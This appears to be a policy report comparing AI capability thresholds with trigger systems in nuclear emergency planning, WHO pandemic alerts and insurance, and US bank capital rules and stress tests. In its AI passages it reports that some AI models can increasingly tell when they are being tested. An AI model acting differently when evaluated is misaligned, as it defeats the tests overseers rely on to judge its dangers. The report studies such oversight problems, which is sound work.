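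The scheme errs on the side of caution when outcomes are hard to predict. Engineers can't reliably predict whether a containment building will survive a severe accident, so a building that is still standing doesn't rule out a General Emergency. One threshold treats the containment as potentially lost when radiation levels inside it suggest that about 20 percent of the cladding has failed. NEI chose that figure because an earlier NRC study had found that it takes roughly that much damage to cause a release large enough to require protective action off site. Karnofsky applied similar reasoning to AI when he proposed that developers assume a model may be dangerous once it passes the hardest practical test.

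All these forecasts start from something that has already gone wrong, so the scheme's anticipatory triggers are much closer to harm than an AI capability threshold, which may apply before anyone has misused a model or any safeguard has failed.

### Three Mile Island

US emergency planning for nuclear plants began as a licensing requirement, not as a response to an accident. From 1958, the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor as nuclear power regulator, required applicants for operating licenses to outline how they would handle radiological emergencies. The resulting plans were "vague and sketchy", according to the NRC's *History of Emergency Preparedness*. As plants grew larger in the 1960s, the commission's safety advisers asked it to reconsider the rules, and in 1970 its staff proposed Appendix E, a list of what emergency plans should contain. The NRC published more detailed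 guidance in 1977.

A 1978 report recommended that planners consider a range of possible accidents instead of a single one. It introduced a 10-mile planning zone for exposure to a radioactive plume and a 50-mile zone for contaminated food and water. Regulators had therefore done some of the work in advance, but plants still had no NRC guidance on emergency action levels.

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor lost coolant, and part of its core melted. The accident ended without a general evacuation, but it showed that the planning requirements were unsatisfactory. Within weeks, the NRC's chairman told a congressional committee that the need for thorough preparation should be obvious.

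The new rules came quickly after the NRC began a formal review in June 1979. It issued its first guidance on action levels that year, including the draft guidelines NUREG-0610. According to the NRC's *Task III.A.2*, the agency proposed changes to its regulations in December and held workshops in four cities the next month. In February 1980 it published NUREG-0654, which it and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used as interim criteria for judging the emergency plans of plants and of state and local governments. The final rule followed later in 1980. The NRC would not issue a new operating license without a satisfactory emergency plan, and plants already running had until April 1981 to produce one.

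The accident probably turned scattered guidance into a binding, standardized system of triggers. This is evidence that regulators would not have built the full scheme on schedule without a scare, though the 1978 report suggests they were moving toward it. The accident also supplied technical knowledge. Later studies found that certain instruments give erratic readings when water no longer covers the core, and NEI includes such readings among the possible signs of an uncovered core.

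NEI's fifth revision, from 2008, formalized changes to emergency planning for hostile attacks. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC found that plants needed more reliable ways to monitor their spent-fuel pools and ordered them to provide a primary and a backup water-level gauge, each with independent power. NEI's sixth revision then added three action levels that used the new gauges.

### The latest revisions

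By the 2020s, the industry thought some of the lowest triggers were too sensitive. NEI (2024) explains that the seventh revision deleted an Unusual Event for releases above twice the permitted limit for an hour, because the plant's ordinary staff could deal with such a small loss of control. The revision also removed two Unusual Events for reactors that are shut down and cold, when plenty of water is available and many staff are on site for maintenance. It lowered radiation that blocks access to equipment needed for normal operation from an Alert to an Unusual Event. The dose thresholds for a General Emergency did not change.

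One deletion corrected a badly designed trigger. The sixth revision had an Alert threshold based on samples of radioactive liquid, which staff might have to collect outside the plant and take to a laboratory. The analysis could take hours, but staff are expected to decide within 15 minutes. NEI acknowledges that nobody examined this threshold carefully enough when it was written, and argues that a dangerous release would cross another threshold anyway.

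The seventh revision also dropped a small piece of forecasting, the analysis of how long a plant could cope without power. A plant declares a Site Area Emergency if it loses all alternating-current power for more than 15 minutes while the reactor is hot, because long blackouts are a major contributor to the risk of core damage. Under the sixth revision, the plant could use that analysis to decide when the blackout became a General Emergency.

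The NRC endorsed the seventh revision in September 2025. Its endorsement means that plants may use the new scheme, but they don't have to.

Small reactors can follow a different, performance-based planning rule, 10 CFR 50.160, which focuses on what an emergency plan must achieve and leaves more of the method to the operator. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the rule is currently open to small modular reactors, reactors that don't use ordinary water as coolant, and certain facilities that don't generate power. On July 1, 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed opening it to all reactors and allowing planning zones that reflect each plant's design and risk. A reactor that could release little radioactive material might then need a much smaller zone than a large reactor.

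The proposal is part of a wider effort to loosen regulation. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said it would remove "unnecessary conservatism" and speed up the deployment of reactors. An executive order of May 2025 gave the agency until November 2026 to finish revising its regulations, according to the NRC's page on the order. Nieh said in July that the commissioners would probably review the final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. The NRC called a different rule the first major change to its reactor regulations since the order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*. That rule lets applicants for commercial licenses reuse test data from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects.

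### What AI companies lack

The barrier matrix works because engineers know the main physical path from a damaged core to a harmful release. They can estimate from the coolant's radioactivity that 2 to 5 percent of the cladding has failed, and they know which barriers remain. With AI, harm often depends on what people do. A model that gives good advice on biological weapons causes a disaster only if somebody wants to use the advice, obtains the materials and succeeds in the laboratory. Researchers can study those steps but can't yet estimate as confidently how much protection each one provides.

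AI companies also lack calibrated instruments. NEI tells plants to set thresholds within the gauge's calibrated range and to verify a reading before relying on it, for instance against a second instrument. It advises against thresholds such as "off-scale high" because the crew may be unable to tell such a reading from a broken gauge. An AI test that every new model passes easily has a similar problem, since a perfect score doesn't show how far the model's ability extends beyond the test. The *International AI Safety Report* also found that some AI models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, which a temperature gauge can't do.

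Drills would be easier for AI companies to copy. NRC rules require emergency training and regular exercises based on set scenarios, which give people practice at making the decision as well as carrying out the response. AI companies use red teams to attack their safeguards, but this doesn't give them practice at deciding whether to delay a valuable model. They could run exercises for that decision without any advance in the science of evaluation.

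The clearest difference between the nuclear scheme and the voluntary company policies is that the nuclear scheme is legally binding. A nuclear operator can't get a license unless the NRC finds reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken in an emergency. Once licensed, the operator must maintain its emergency plan, and people with no direct responsibility for the emergency program must review the program regularly. The operator needs the NRC's approval before making a change that would make the plan less effective. Under Google DeepMind's framework, by contrast, company staff can move an alert threshold after deciding that a model remains far from a Critical level.

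An AI capability threshold also serves a different purpose from an emergency action level. An action level shows that a plant's protections are failing, so the closest AI counterpart would be a trigger for stolen model weights or a widespread jailbreak. A capability threshold is more like the decision about how much emergency planning a reactor needs before it starts up. The planning zones of 1978 and the proposed zones for 2026 both depend on what an accident could release, even if the plant has never had one. The NRC has therefore been willing to require preparation for a latent hazard, but in cases where engineers could calculate the possible release from the reactor's design.

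## Pandemics: alert phases, emergency declarations and payout triggers

Most public-health triggers take effect only after people have started falling ill, because nobody can calculate in advance how much harm a new virus could do. Engineers can make a comparable estimate for a reactor, working out how much radioactive material it could release before it starts up. The World Health Organization (WHO) has used two such public-health triggers, a numbered scale for influenza and a general emergency declaration. The World Bank tried another that released money according to a formula.

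### Six phases and a mostly mild pandemic

In 2009 WHO's influenza scale had six phases.

| Phase | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1 | No animal virus in circulation is known to have infected people |
| 2 | An animal virus that has infected people in the past is a potential pandemic threat |
| 3 | An animal or mixed virus causes occasional human cases or small clusters but doesn't spread easily |
| 4 | The virus causes sustained outbreaks among people |
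| 5 | It spreads between people in at least two countries of one WHO region |
| 6 | It also causes community outbreaks in a country of another WHO region |

The lower phases gave some warning before a pandemic, while the top two depended on geography. Medical Xpress (2009) reported that the world was in phase 3 in April 2009 because the bird flu H5N1 occasionally infected people. A different virus, a strain of H1N1 from pigs, caused the pandemic and was already spreading in Mexico and the United States. WHO moved to phase 4 on April 27 and to phase 5 two days later. *The WHO Pandemic Phases* reproduces the 2009 wording, under which phase 5 was a strong signal that a pandemic was imminent and that countries had little time left to finish their plans. WHO announced phase 6 on June 11.

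WHO's *What is phase 6?* (2009), published the same day, described the pandemic's severity as moderate. Most people recovered without medical care, and countries were seeing about as much severe illness as in an ordinary flu season. The virus still reached phase 6, the top phase, because the condition for that phase did not include severity. One of WHO's regional directors had to explain that the new phase was "not a sign the disease has grown more dangerous", according to Scoop's *"The world should stay on its toes," says WHO* (2009).

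One reason to track geographic spread is that laboratories can confirm within weeks that a virus has reached a second continent, while early estimates of its death rate are unreliable because many mild cases go uncounted. But planners had tied expensive responses to the phases. WHO's planned actions for phases 5 and 6 included switching to pandemic vaccine production if manufacturers hadn't already done so, and some governments had signed advance vaccine contracts that took effect when WHO announced phase 6. Much of this planning was based on H5N1, which killed a large share of the people known to have caught it. A trigger based on spread therefore started a response designed for a far deadlier virus.

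Critics accused WHO of declaring a "fake pandemic" to enrich vaccine makers. An outside committee reviewed the agency's conduct and found no evidence of malfeasance, according to the People's Health Movement's *International Health Regulations*. Margaret Chan, then WHO's Director-General, had already said the committee's draft cleared the agency of the charge, IP-Watch reported in *Committee Nears Final Review Of WHO Performance On H1N1 Pandemic* (2011).

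In its final report, WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), the committee was more worried about the next pandemic. It thought the world had been lucky that relatively few people died, and found the world ill-prepared for a severe pandemic. It attributed the strong response partly to a common belief in public health that officials should err on the side of safety when they face uncertainty and possibly serious harm. Officials who act on that belief will inevitably raise some false alarms. The committee also criticized the phases as needlessly complex and wanted a better way to assess severity.

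WHO replaced the six phases in 2013 with four, which ASSET's *Pandemic (influenza)* lists as interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. They take account of the disease a virus causes as well as its spread. WHO (2013) also told countries to base their actions on their own situation, because a global phase is only an average. During an alert, one country might be fighting an outbreak while another was still preparing. This change removed the main cause of the problems in 2009, but it also left the phases without a fixed national response, so they now describe the global situation more than they trigger action.

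### Declaring an international emergency

The International Health Regulations cover many more dangers than influenza. They are a legally binding agreement among almost all countries, and their current form took effect in 2007. The earlier regulations relied on a list of notifiable diseases, which was of little help with a disease nobody had seen before. The new ones added a decision instrument, Annex 2, that asks a government four questions about an unusual health event:

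- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of completing its assessment. The fourth question concerns how other countries might react, and the risk of a bad reaction gives a government a reason to keep quiet even as it counts toward the duty to report. A government must report even one case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus, or human influenza caused by a new subtype, regardless of the answers.

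Notification doesn't by itself create an emergency. WHO's Director-General decides whether there is one, normally after hearing from a committee of outside experts. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated international response, but none of these conditions has a numerical threshold.

The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, applied them on May 17, 2026, two days after officials declared an outbreak of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the usual Ebola virus. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) listed only eight laboratory-confirmed cases in Ituri, the Congolese province at the center of the outbreak, but 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Two people with no apparent link to each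 other had traveled from Congo to Kampala, Uganda's capital, and tested positive there within 24 hours of each other. Eight of the first 13 samples collected in Congo were positive. Tedros took this as a sign that the outbreak was much larger than reported and treated the gaps in the data as a reason to act, whereas a fixed threshold of, say, 100 confirmed cases would have forced him to wait.

WHO (2026) noted that this was the first time a Director-General had declared such an emergency before convening the committee. The committee met on May 19 and agreed with him. In the previous large Congolese outbreak, which began in 2018, the committee met three times without recommending a declaration, and WHO did not declare an emergency until July 2019, almost a year after the outbreak began. The same wording can therefore lead to a declaration in two days or in eleven months, depending on who applies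 it and how.

In 2026 the delay came before WHO had a decision to make, so even the quickest determination could not have made up for it. Investigators believed the virus had already been spreading for a couple of months, according to Anderson (2026), in *WHO: Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat But Not a Global Pandemic Risk*. Ituri was at war, and health workers could easily mistake the early symptoms for malaria or typhoid. The region's usual tests were designed for another Ebola virus and missed this one. Samples had to travel 1,700 kilometers to Kinshasa, which then had the only Congolese laboratory able to identify it.

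### What the declaration set in motion

An emergency declaration lets WHO's Director-General issue temporary recommendations. *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) asked Congo and Uganda to monitor every contact of a patient for 21 days, investigate each alert within 24 hours and screen travelers leaving the country. It asked their neighbors to arrange laboratory testing and prepare response teams. It also advised governments not to deny entry to travelers from the affected countries.

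The recommendations are not binding. Anderson reported that by May 20 the United States, which had withdrawn from WHO, had barred citizens of Congo, Uganda and Sudan. Three days earlier, WHO had said that such restrictions had "no basis in science" and would push travelers toward unmonitored crossings.

There was no approved vaccine or treatment for Bundibugyo virus. The most promising vaccine candidate was six to nine months from having doses ready for a trial. Another might have had doses in two or three months, but no animal data yet suggested that it worked. With delays this long, a trigger set off by an outbreak comes too late to have a vaccine ready, however sensitive the trigger is.

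By November 17, Congo had recorded 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Only the West African epidemic of 2014–2016 had been larger. Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency* describes attacks on health teams and strikes by medical staff, some of whom had gone unpaid since August. WHO had declared the emergency quickly by its own standards, but the declaration couldn't provide security for health teams or pay medical staff.

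### The pandemic emergency tier

Countries agreed in 2024 to add a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency, and the change took effect on September 19, 2025. An event must first qualify as an ordinary international emergency and be caused by a communicable disease. It must also be spreading widely within and between several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of each. Finally, it must require rapid international action that involves whole governments and societies.

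The phrase "at high risk" lets the Director-General act before hospitals are full, so the tier is partly anticipatory, though an outbreak must already be under way. The conditions also correct the main fault of the 2009 phases, since wide spread alone isn't enough. A virus as mild as H1N1 could spread worldwide without meeting them if hospitals still had spare capacity.

Tedros considered the new tier in May 2026 and found that the Ebola outbreak did not qualify. He reached the same conclusion after the committee met again in August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). In November he kept the ordinary emergency in force. Not every country accepts the new rules; the United States rejected the 2024 amendments in July 2025.

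### Insurance that paid by formula

The World Bank tried to remove this kind of judgment from funding decisions. After donors were slow to help West Africa during the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic, it launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which Fortune (2016) described as an attempt to prevent such delays. Part of the facility was insurance. Investors bought bonds that paid interest, and if an outbreak met set conditions, some or all of their money would go to the affected countries. The Bank also bought more conventional insurance on similar terms.

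For Ebola, the bonds and insurance together could pay up to $150 million. The first condition was the number of confirmed deaths:

| Confirmed deaths | Payment |
|---|---|
| 250 | $45 million |
| 750 | $90 million |
| 2,500 | $150 million |

The disease also had to cross a border and cause at least 20 confirmed deaths in a second country.

The next large Ebola outbreak began in eastern Congo in 2018. Insurance Insider ILS's *Pandemic bond back on watch after 170 Ebola deaths* reported that the bond was nearing its 250-death trigger. The outbreak soon passed that figure and had killed about 2,300 people by the time it ended in 2020. The insurance still paid nothing, because Uganda recorded only a handful of deaths. A World Bank official told the journalist Strohecker in 2019 that the bonds were meant for cross-border events and required a set number of cases or deaths in more than one country.

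An outbreak that killed 280 people in one country and 20 in its neighbor could thus have released $45 million, while one that killed over 2,000 in a single country released none. Insurers use the term "basis risk" for this mismatch between a formula and the actual loss. The border condition probably made sense to investors, who wanted to insure against a rare regional disaster like the West African one. It made less sense in a country as large as Congo, where an epidemic can spread through several provinces without crossing a border.

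DFAT's *World Bank Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* explains that the facility also had a cash window for the period between the start of an outbreak and the arrival of large-scale aid. A steering body could approve payments from this window, so they could be adapted to an outbreak that the bonds' payout formula hadn't anticipated. Artemis' *World Bank's PEF to pay another $20m for Congo Ebola response* reported one cash grant of up to $20 million for Congo at a time when the bonds had not paid out.

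Covid-19 met the insurance conditions, though slowly. The terms required that at least 12 weeks pass from the start of the outbreak and that the outbreak reach minimum levels of size, spread and growth. AIR Worldwide, the independent firm that did the calculations, reported on April 17, 2020, that all the conditions had been met. Ten days later the steering body allocated $195.84 million, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020). That was 88 days after WHO declared an international emergency.

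The money came earlier in its recipients' outbreaks than the date suggests, though critics could fairly call it late. When the insurance was triggered, the world's poorest countries had reported 4,653 cases, 0.62 percent of the global total. Some of them may have received the money before their first large wave, though limited testing must have hidden many infections.

The World Bank closed the facility in April 2021. In the 2026 Ebola outbreak, some of the Bank's most useful help came from projects it had funded years earlier, which did not have to wait for a death count. The World Bank (2026) reported that a high-security laboratory it had helped set up in eastern Congo had become the central testing hub. Congo coordinated its response from an operations center that the Bank had paid to renovate four years before, in a building that also held emergency supplies. Paying out on a forecast,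 as some humanitarian funds do for floods and droughts, can also shorten the wait.

### Hospital admissions in Austin

From May 2020, the City of Austin, Texas, set its Covid-19 restrictions mainly to protect its hospitals. It used five color-coded stages, each with its own advice on social distancing and limits on businesses. The stage depended on the number of new Covid-19 patients admitted each day to all the area's hospitals, averaged over seven days. In 2021, Stage 4 began at an average of 30 admissions a day and Stage 5, the strictest, at 50.

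*Designing COVID-19 staged alert systems*, a post by the researchers behind the system, explains that hospital admissions are a reliable sign of recent transmission and of a coming surge in patients. Case counts can give earlier warning, but they rise and fall with the number of people tested. Patients in intensive care are easy to count, but their number rises later, when a city has less time to respond.

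The researchers also tried to calculate where the thresholds should be. Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021), in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, simulated many possible epidemics and searched for triggers that would require the least time under strict measures while meeting one condition:

probability that intensive care stays within capacity ≥ a chosen high level.

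In the simulations, Austin's approach was highly likely to protect intensive care. The alternatives, including French thresholds based on intensive-care occupancy and a widely used guide to reopening schools and businesses, either kept restrictions in place too long or imposed them too late to prevent severe surges.

These results come from a model that assumes the public complies. In August 2021, admissions passed 50 a day and the city moved to Stage 5, the strictest stage, but an order by the governor of Texas prevented it from requiring masks or closing businesses, so its measures were mostly advisory. *Projections for Austin's COVID-19 staged alert system* found that the city could become vulnerable to rapid surges once it relaxed to Stage 1. The paper proposed monitoring reported cases as well as admissions, which substantially reduced the risk of overwhelming the hospitals in its projections.

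### Scoring viruses before they spread among people

Influenza experts have also built something much closer to a capability evaluation. After the 2009 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed the Influenza Risk Assessment Tool, which experts use to score influenza viruses that circulate in animals and don't yet spread easily between people. They estimate how likely each virus is to start spreading easily between people and how much harm it would do if it did.

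They give the virus a score from 1 to 10 on each of ten criteria:

- **The virus:** its genetic makeup, its ability to attach to cells in the human airway, its transmission between laboratory animals, and its susceptibility to antiviral drugs.
- **The human population:** existing immunity, the severity of the disease in people, and how well candidate vaccines match the virus.
- **Its ecology:** where it circulates in animals, which species it infects, and how often it infects people.

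The tool combines the scores into a weighted average for each question:

risk score = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*s*₁₀

Here *s* is the score on a criterion and *w* is its weight. The weights add up to one and depend on each criterion's rank in importance, from about 0.29 for the first to 0.01 for the last. The ranking differs between the two questions, so severity of disease comes first for impact but counts for very little in the likelihood of emergence. If new evidence raises the score on the top criterion by two points, the overall score rises by nearly 0.6.

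Some of the evidence comes from direct tests. For instance, researchers study transmission by infecting ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do, and checking whether healthy ferrets nearby become infected. Like an AI capability evaluation, this test reveals a latent ability. Experiments that might make a virus more transmissible raise a separate problem and have their own review system.

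CDC has used the tool to follow H5N1, the virus that had kept the world in phase 3 before the 2009 pandemic. A strain from a wild duck in South Carolina scored 4.4 for emergence and 5.1 for impact. In 2024, after H5N1 had spread among American dairy cattle, CDC scored a virus from an infected farm worker in Texas at 5.79 for emergence and 6.12 for impact, both of which it considers moderate. The highest-scoring virus of the tool's first decade was an H7N9 bird flu from 2017, which scored 6.5 and 7.5.

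CDC's tool ranks viruses against one another, so a score of 5.79 does not mean a 58 percent chance of a pandemic. No virus CDC had scored by 2024 had gone on to cause a pandemic, so nobody has been able to check how the scores relate to absolute risk. Koessler and colleagues had a similar reason for basing AI companies' decisions on capabilities instead of estimated probabilities of harm.

WHO has had its own version, the Tool for Influenza Pandemic Risk Assessment, since 2016. It uses much the same criteria and also separates the likelihood of a pandemic from its impact. Experts from several countries contribute to the scores, which can help WHO compare viruses that worry different governments.

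No score on either tool obliges anyone to act, for example by requiring a government to buy vaccine doses, watch farms more closely or vaccinate farm workers. Officials use the results to decide which viruses to study more closely and which candidate vaccine strains to prepare, so that manufacturers have a head start if one begins to spread. They may also use them when choosing vaccines to stockpile. The US government has made two vaccine decisions that the H5N1 scores did not require. In 2024 it ordered about 4.8 million doses of H5 vaccine, and the following year it canceled a contract of roughly $590 million with Moderna to develop pandemic influenza vaccines, including one for H5.

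Public-health agencies therefore built the measuring part of an anticipatory trigger without prompting from a safety movement, though they had several past influenza pandemics to learn from. They left out the binding response that makes an AI if-then commitment demanding. The scores also cover only viruses that somebody has found and chosen to assess. The ancestors of the 2009 virus circulated in pigs for years without anyone recognizing the threat.

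A step later, the International Health Regulations set the closest thing to a binding trigger. A government must notify WHO once a new influenza subtype infects a single person, even if the illness is mild and the patient infects nobody else. This duty can start well before a pandemic, but it only requires the government to report the case.

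## Banks: capital thresholds and stress tests

US bank supervisors must do much more than a government that finds a new influenza virus. When a bank's capital ratios fall below set levels, federal law requires supervisors to restrict what the bank does, and at the lowest level they normally have to close it within 90 days. Congress introduced this system, known as prompt corrective action, in 1991, after supervisors had put off closures for much of the 1980s.

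A bank's capital is roughly the value of its assets minus what it owes. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with plenty of it can lose money without endangering its depositors. Once the capital is gone, further losses fall on creditors, uninsured depositors and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which guarantees deposits up to a limit.

### Forbearance and the savings-and-loan failures

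Savings-and-loan associations, or thrifts, took short-term deposits and made 30-year mortgages at fixed rates. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. Their supervisor, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, responded by lowering the capital requirement from 5 percent to 4 in 1980 and to 3 in 1982, and by allowing more generous accounting. This was industry-wide forbearance, and it included moving the threshold, which AI companies are also tempted to do.

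The Bank Board delayed closing insolvent thrifts because their insurance fund didn't have enough money to repay all the depositors, and because lower interest rates might have rescued many of the thrifts. But the delay gave the owners a reason to gamble. Suppose a thrift with no capital left puts $100 million of insured deposits into a project with an even chance of gaining $30 million or losing $50 million. On average the project loses $10 million. But the owners keep any gain and the insurance fund covers any loss, so the gamble is worth $15 million to the owners on average.

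Politics made it easier to delay. In 1987 federal examiners in San Francisco recommended seizing Lincoln Savings, a California thrift, after five US senators had met regulators about the case. The Bank Board moved the matter to Washington, and the government did not seize the thrift until 1989. The failure cost about $3 billion. Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut of the FDIC later estimated that the whole thrift crisis cost about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion.

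### The capital categories

The 1991 law sorts banks into five categories. eCFR's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013) gives the ratios for national banks, in a text current to June 2026:

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
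| Undercapitalized | below 8% | below 6% | below 4.5% | below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | below 6% | below 4% | below 3% | below 3% |

Common equity tier 1 is mostly shareholders' money, and the other two measures add instruments that absorb losses less reliably. The first three ratios divide capital by risk-weighted assets, in which a business loan usually counts in full and a US Treasury bond counts as zero. The leverage ratio divides tier 1 capital by total assets, whatever their risk. A bank must meet the threshold for every ratio to stay in one of the top two categories. It falls into the fifth category, critically undercapitalized, when its tangible equity is 2 percent of total assets or less.

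An undercapitalized bank must file a plan to restore its capital within 45 days. It faces limits on dividends and growth, and any company that controls it must guarantee the plan, up to 5 percent of the bank's assets. A significantly undercapitalized bank also faces limits on senior executives' pay. A critically undercapitalized bank faces further restrictions on its activities and its payments on subordinated debt, which ranks behind other debts. The supervisor must then appoint a receiver or conservator within 90 days, unless it and the FDIC document why another course would be better. The exceptions become very narrow after about a year.

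Classification is nearly automatic, because a bank enters a category no later than the date its quarterly report is due. Supervisors may treat an unsafe bank as one category lower. Under the regulation in the eCFR, however, they cannot move a bank into the critical category this way, so entry into that category depends only on the bank's capital figure.

The categories are also closer together than they look. A bank with $10 billion of assets and $500 million of capital has a leverage ratio of 5 percent, enough for the top category on that measure. If it loses $310 million, about 3 percent of its assets, its ratio falls to just under 2 percent, which puts it in the bottom category. If the bank recognizes the loss all at once, it skips the steps in between.

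### Why the capital ratios lagged

After the 2008 crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to study the prompt corrective action system. CLMR's *Government Accountability Office Reports On Prompt Corrective Action Framework* explains that the study covered losses to the deposit insurance fund and whether the thresholds helped regulators deal with troubled banks. In its 2011 report, the GAO found that every bank that failed after entering the lower capital categories had cost the fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never gone through the process. Capital ratios tended to fall after other signs of trouble, such as poor earnings or a heavy concentration in construction loans, so the GAO suggested adding triggers that don't depend on capital.

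The inspectors general of the banking agencies reviewed the rule's use the same year and found that supervisors had generally applied it properly, but that the speed of the downturn and the rule's reliance on capital had limited its effect. One exception was IndyMac, a California thrift. In May 2008 its parent gave it $18 million, and an official at its supervisor let it count the money in its March figures, so it could report that it had still been in the top category at the end of March. It failed in July. Washington Mutual, a far larger thrift, failed that September while still well capitalized, after depositors withdrew $16.7 billion in ten days.

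One cause of the lag is that a bank's capital depends on the stated value of its assets, and a loan can be in trouble long before the bank writes it down. Silicon Valley Bank was a more extreme case in 2023. It had bought long-term government-backed bonds when interest rates were low, and they lost value as rates rose. The bank said it would hold most of them until they matured, so accounting rules let it leave the losses on those bonds out of its capital. At the end of 2022 those losses were about $15 billion, against equity of about $16 billion. Depositors, most of whose money was above the insurance limit, withdrew $42 billion on March 9 and asked for another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank that morning, when its reported capital still put it in the top category.

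The bank never crossed a capital threshold, so its failure didn't depend on regulators declining to enforce one. Examiners had found weaknesses in its management and its handling of interest-rate risk, but those findings didn't trigger mandatory action. In its review of the 2023 failures, the GAO revisited the case for triggers other than capital.

### A recession on paper

A stress test is meant to find a bank's weaknesses before they show up in its accounts. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was at the Treasury in 2009 when the government first used one. He recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) that investors at the time assumed the worst because banks couldn't credibly explain their losses. Officials assumed a deeper recession than forecasters expected, estimated what it would cost each of 19 large institutions,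 and told ten of them to raise $75 billion in total. Nine of the ten raised the money privately within six months.

The Federal Reserve now tests large banks every year. It writes a scenario, feeds the banks' data into its own models, and projects each bank's losses, income and capital. The scenario becomes harsher in good times. For example, unemployment must peak at 10 percent or more, so it has to rise further when it starts lower.

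The 2026 stress test, which the Federal Reserve (2026) published in June, simulated a 5.5-point rise in unemployment to 10 percent, a 30 percent fall in house prices and a 58 percent fall in share prices. The 32 banks lost nearly $708 billion in the simulation, and their combined common equity ratio fell from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent.

Since 2020 the projected fall has helped set each bank's capital requirement through the stress capital buffer:

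buffer = the greater of 2.5% and (starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + one year's planned dividends)

All of these are percentages of risk-weighted assets. A hypothetical bank with $200 billion of such assets and $24 billion of common equity has a ratio of 12 percent. If the ratio drops to 9.2 percent in the test, it has fallen 2.8 points. The bank's plan to pay $1 billion in dividends adds 0.5 points, for a buffer of 3.3 percent. With the 4.5 percent minimum that applies to every bank, it needs 7.8 percent, or $15.6 billion. The largest and most complex banks also carry a surcharge. A bank that falls below its total requirement faces automatic limits on dividends and executive bonuses, as Hello Banker's *US Federal Reserve Board announces final individual capital requirements for large banks* (2025) explains.

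Under the anticipatory trigger, a simulated recession sets the threshold, and the bank's actual capital determines whether the restrictions apply. In 2009, the simulated losses alone were enough to make banks raise money.

A stress test can miss the risk that causes a bank to fail. Silicon Valley Bank was not due for its first test until 2024, and the main scenario in the years before its failure had interest rates falling, which would have raised the value of its bonds. Ten-year rates also fell in the main scenarios of 2025 and 2026. The Federal Reserve has separately tested a scenario with high inflation, but the results of its exploratory tests don't affect capital requirements.

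### Whether to publish the models in advance

Banking trade groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024. They argued that it should publish its models and scenarios in draft and invite comment before using them to set requirements. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to propose doing so, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. Barr voted against it.

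Schroeder (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon* that Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as vice chair for supervision, wanted to end what she called an "opaque and unnecessarily unpredictable framework". Banks had been unable to see some of the equations and variables that helped determine how much capital they needed. Banks can't point out errors in a model they can't see, and large unexplained changes in their capital requirements make planning harder. These are good reasons for openness when a test result has legal consequences.

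Barr's main worry was that banks would prepare for the test instead of for a recession. He described the "macro hedges" that some banks bought in the late 2010s, short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, they would have become too expensive to renew. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. It arose while parts of the models were still secret, so secrecy evidently doesn't prevent gaming, though full publication probably makes it easier.

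Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, also objected that banks would complain about assumptions that raised their requirements but not about those that understated their risks, so each round of comments could weaken the test. He added that banks might rely on the Federal Reserve's models instead of maintaining their own, and concentrate their holdings in assets that fared well under those models. By his account, new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. According to the proposal, changes to the revenue model would largely offset this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last. The proposal also acknowledged that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much.

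His fear that the models would become outdated had a precedent. Before 2008 the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that bought and guaranteed mortgages, ran a stress test whose model it had published as a regulation. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found in a 2015 paper that the regulator had left the model's estimates unchanged for years, and that its house-price scenario was too mild. The government took over both companies in September 2008.

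Barr proposed removing the tests from the calculation of capital requirements and raising the ordinary requirements to compensate. The Federal Reserve would then have no legal reason to publish its models. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, said the proposal was inconsistent with the law and the Federal Reserve's commitments, according to Banking Dive. Senator Elizabeth Warren sided with Barr on the wider principle, saying that "certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide."

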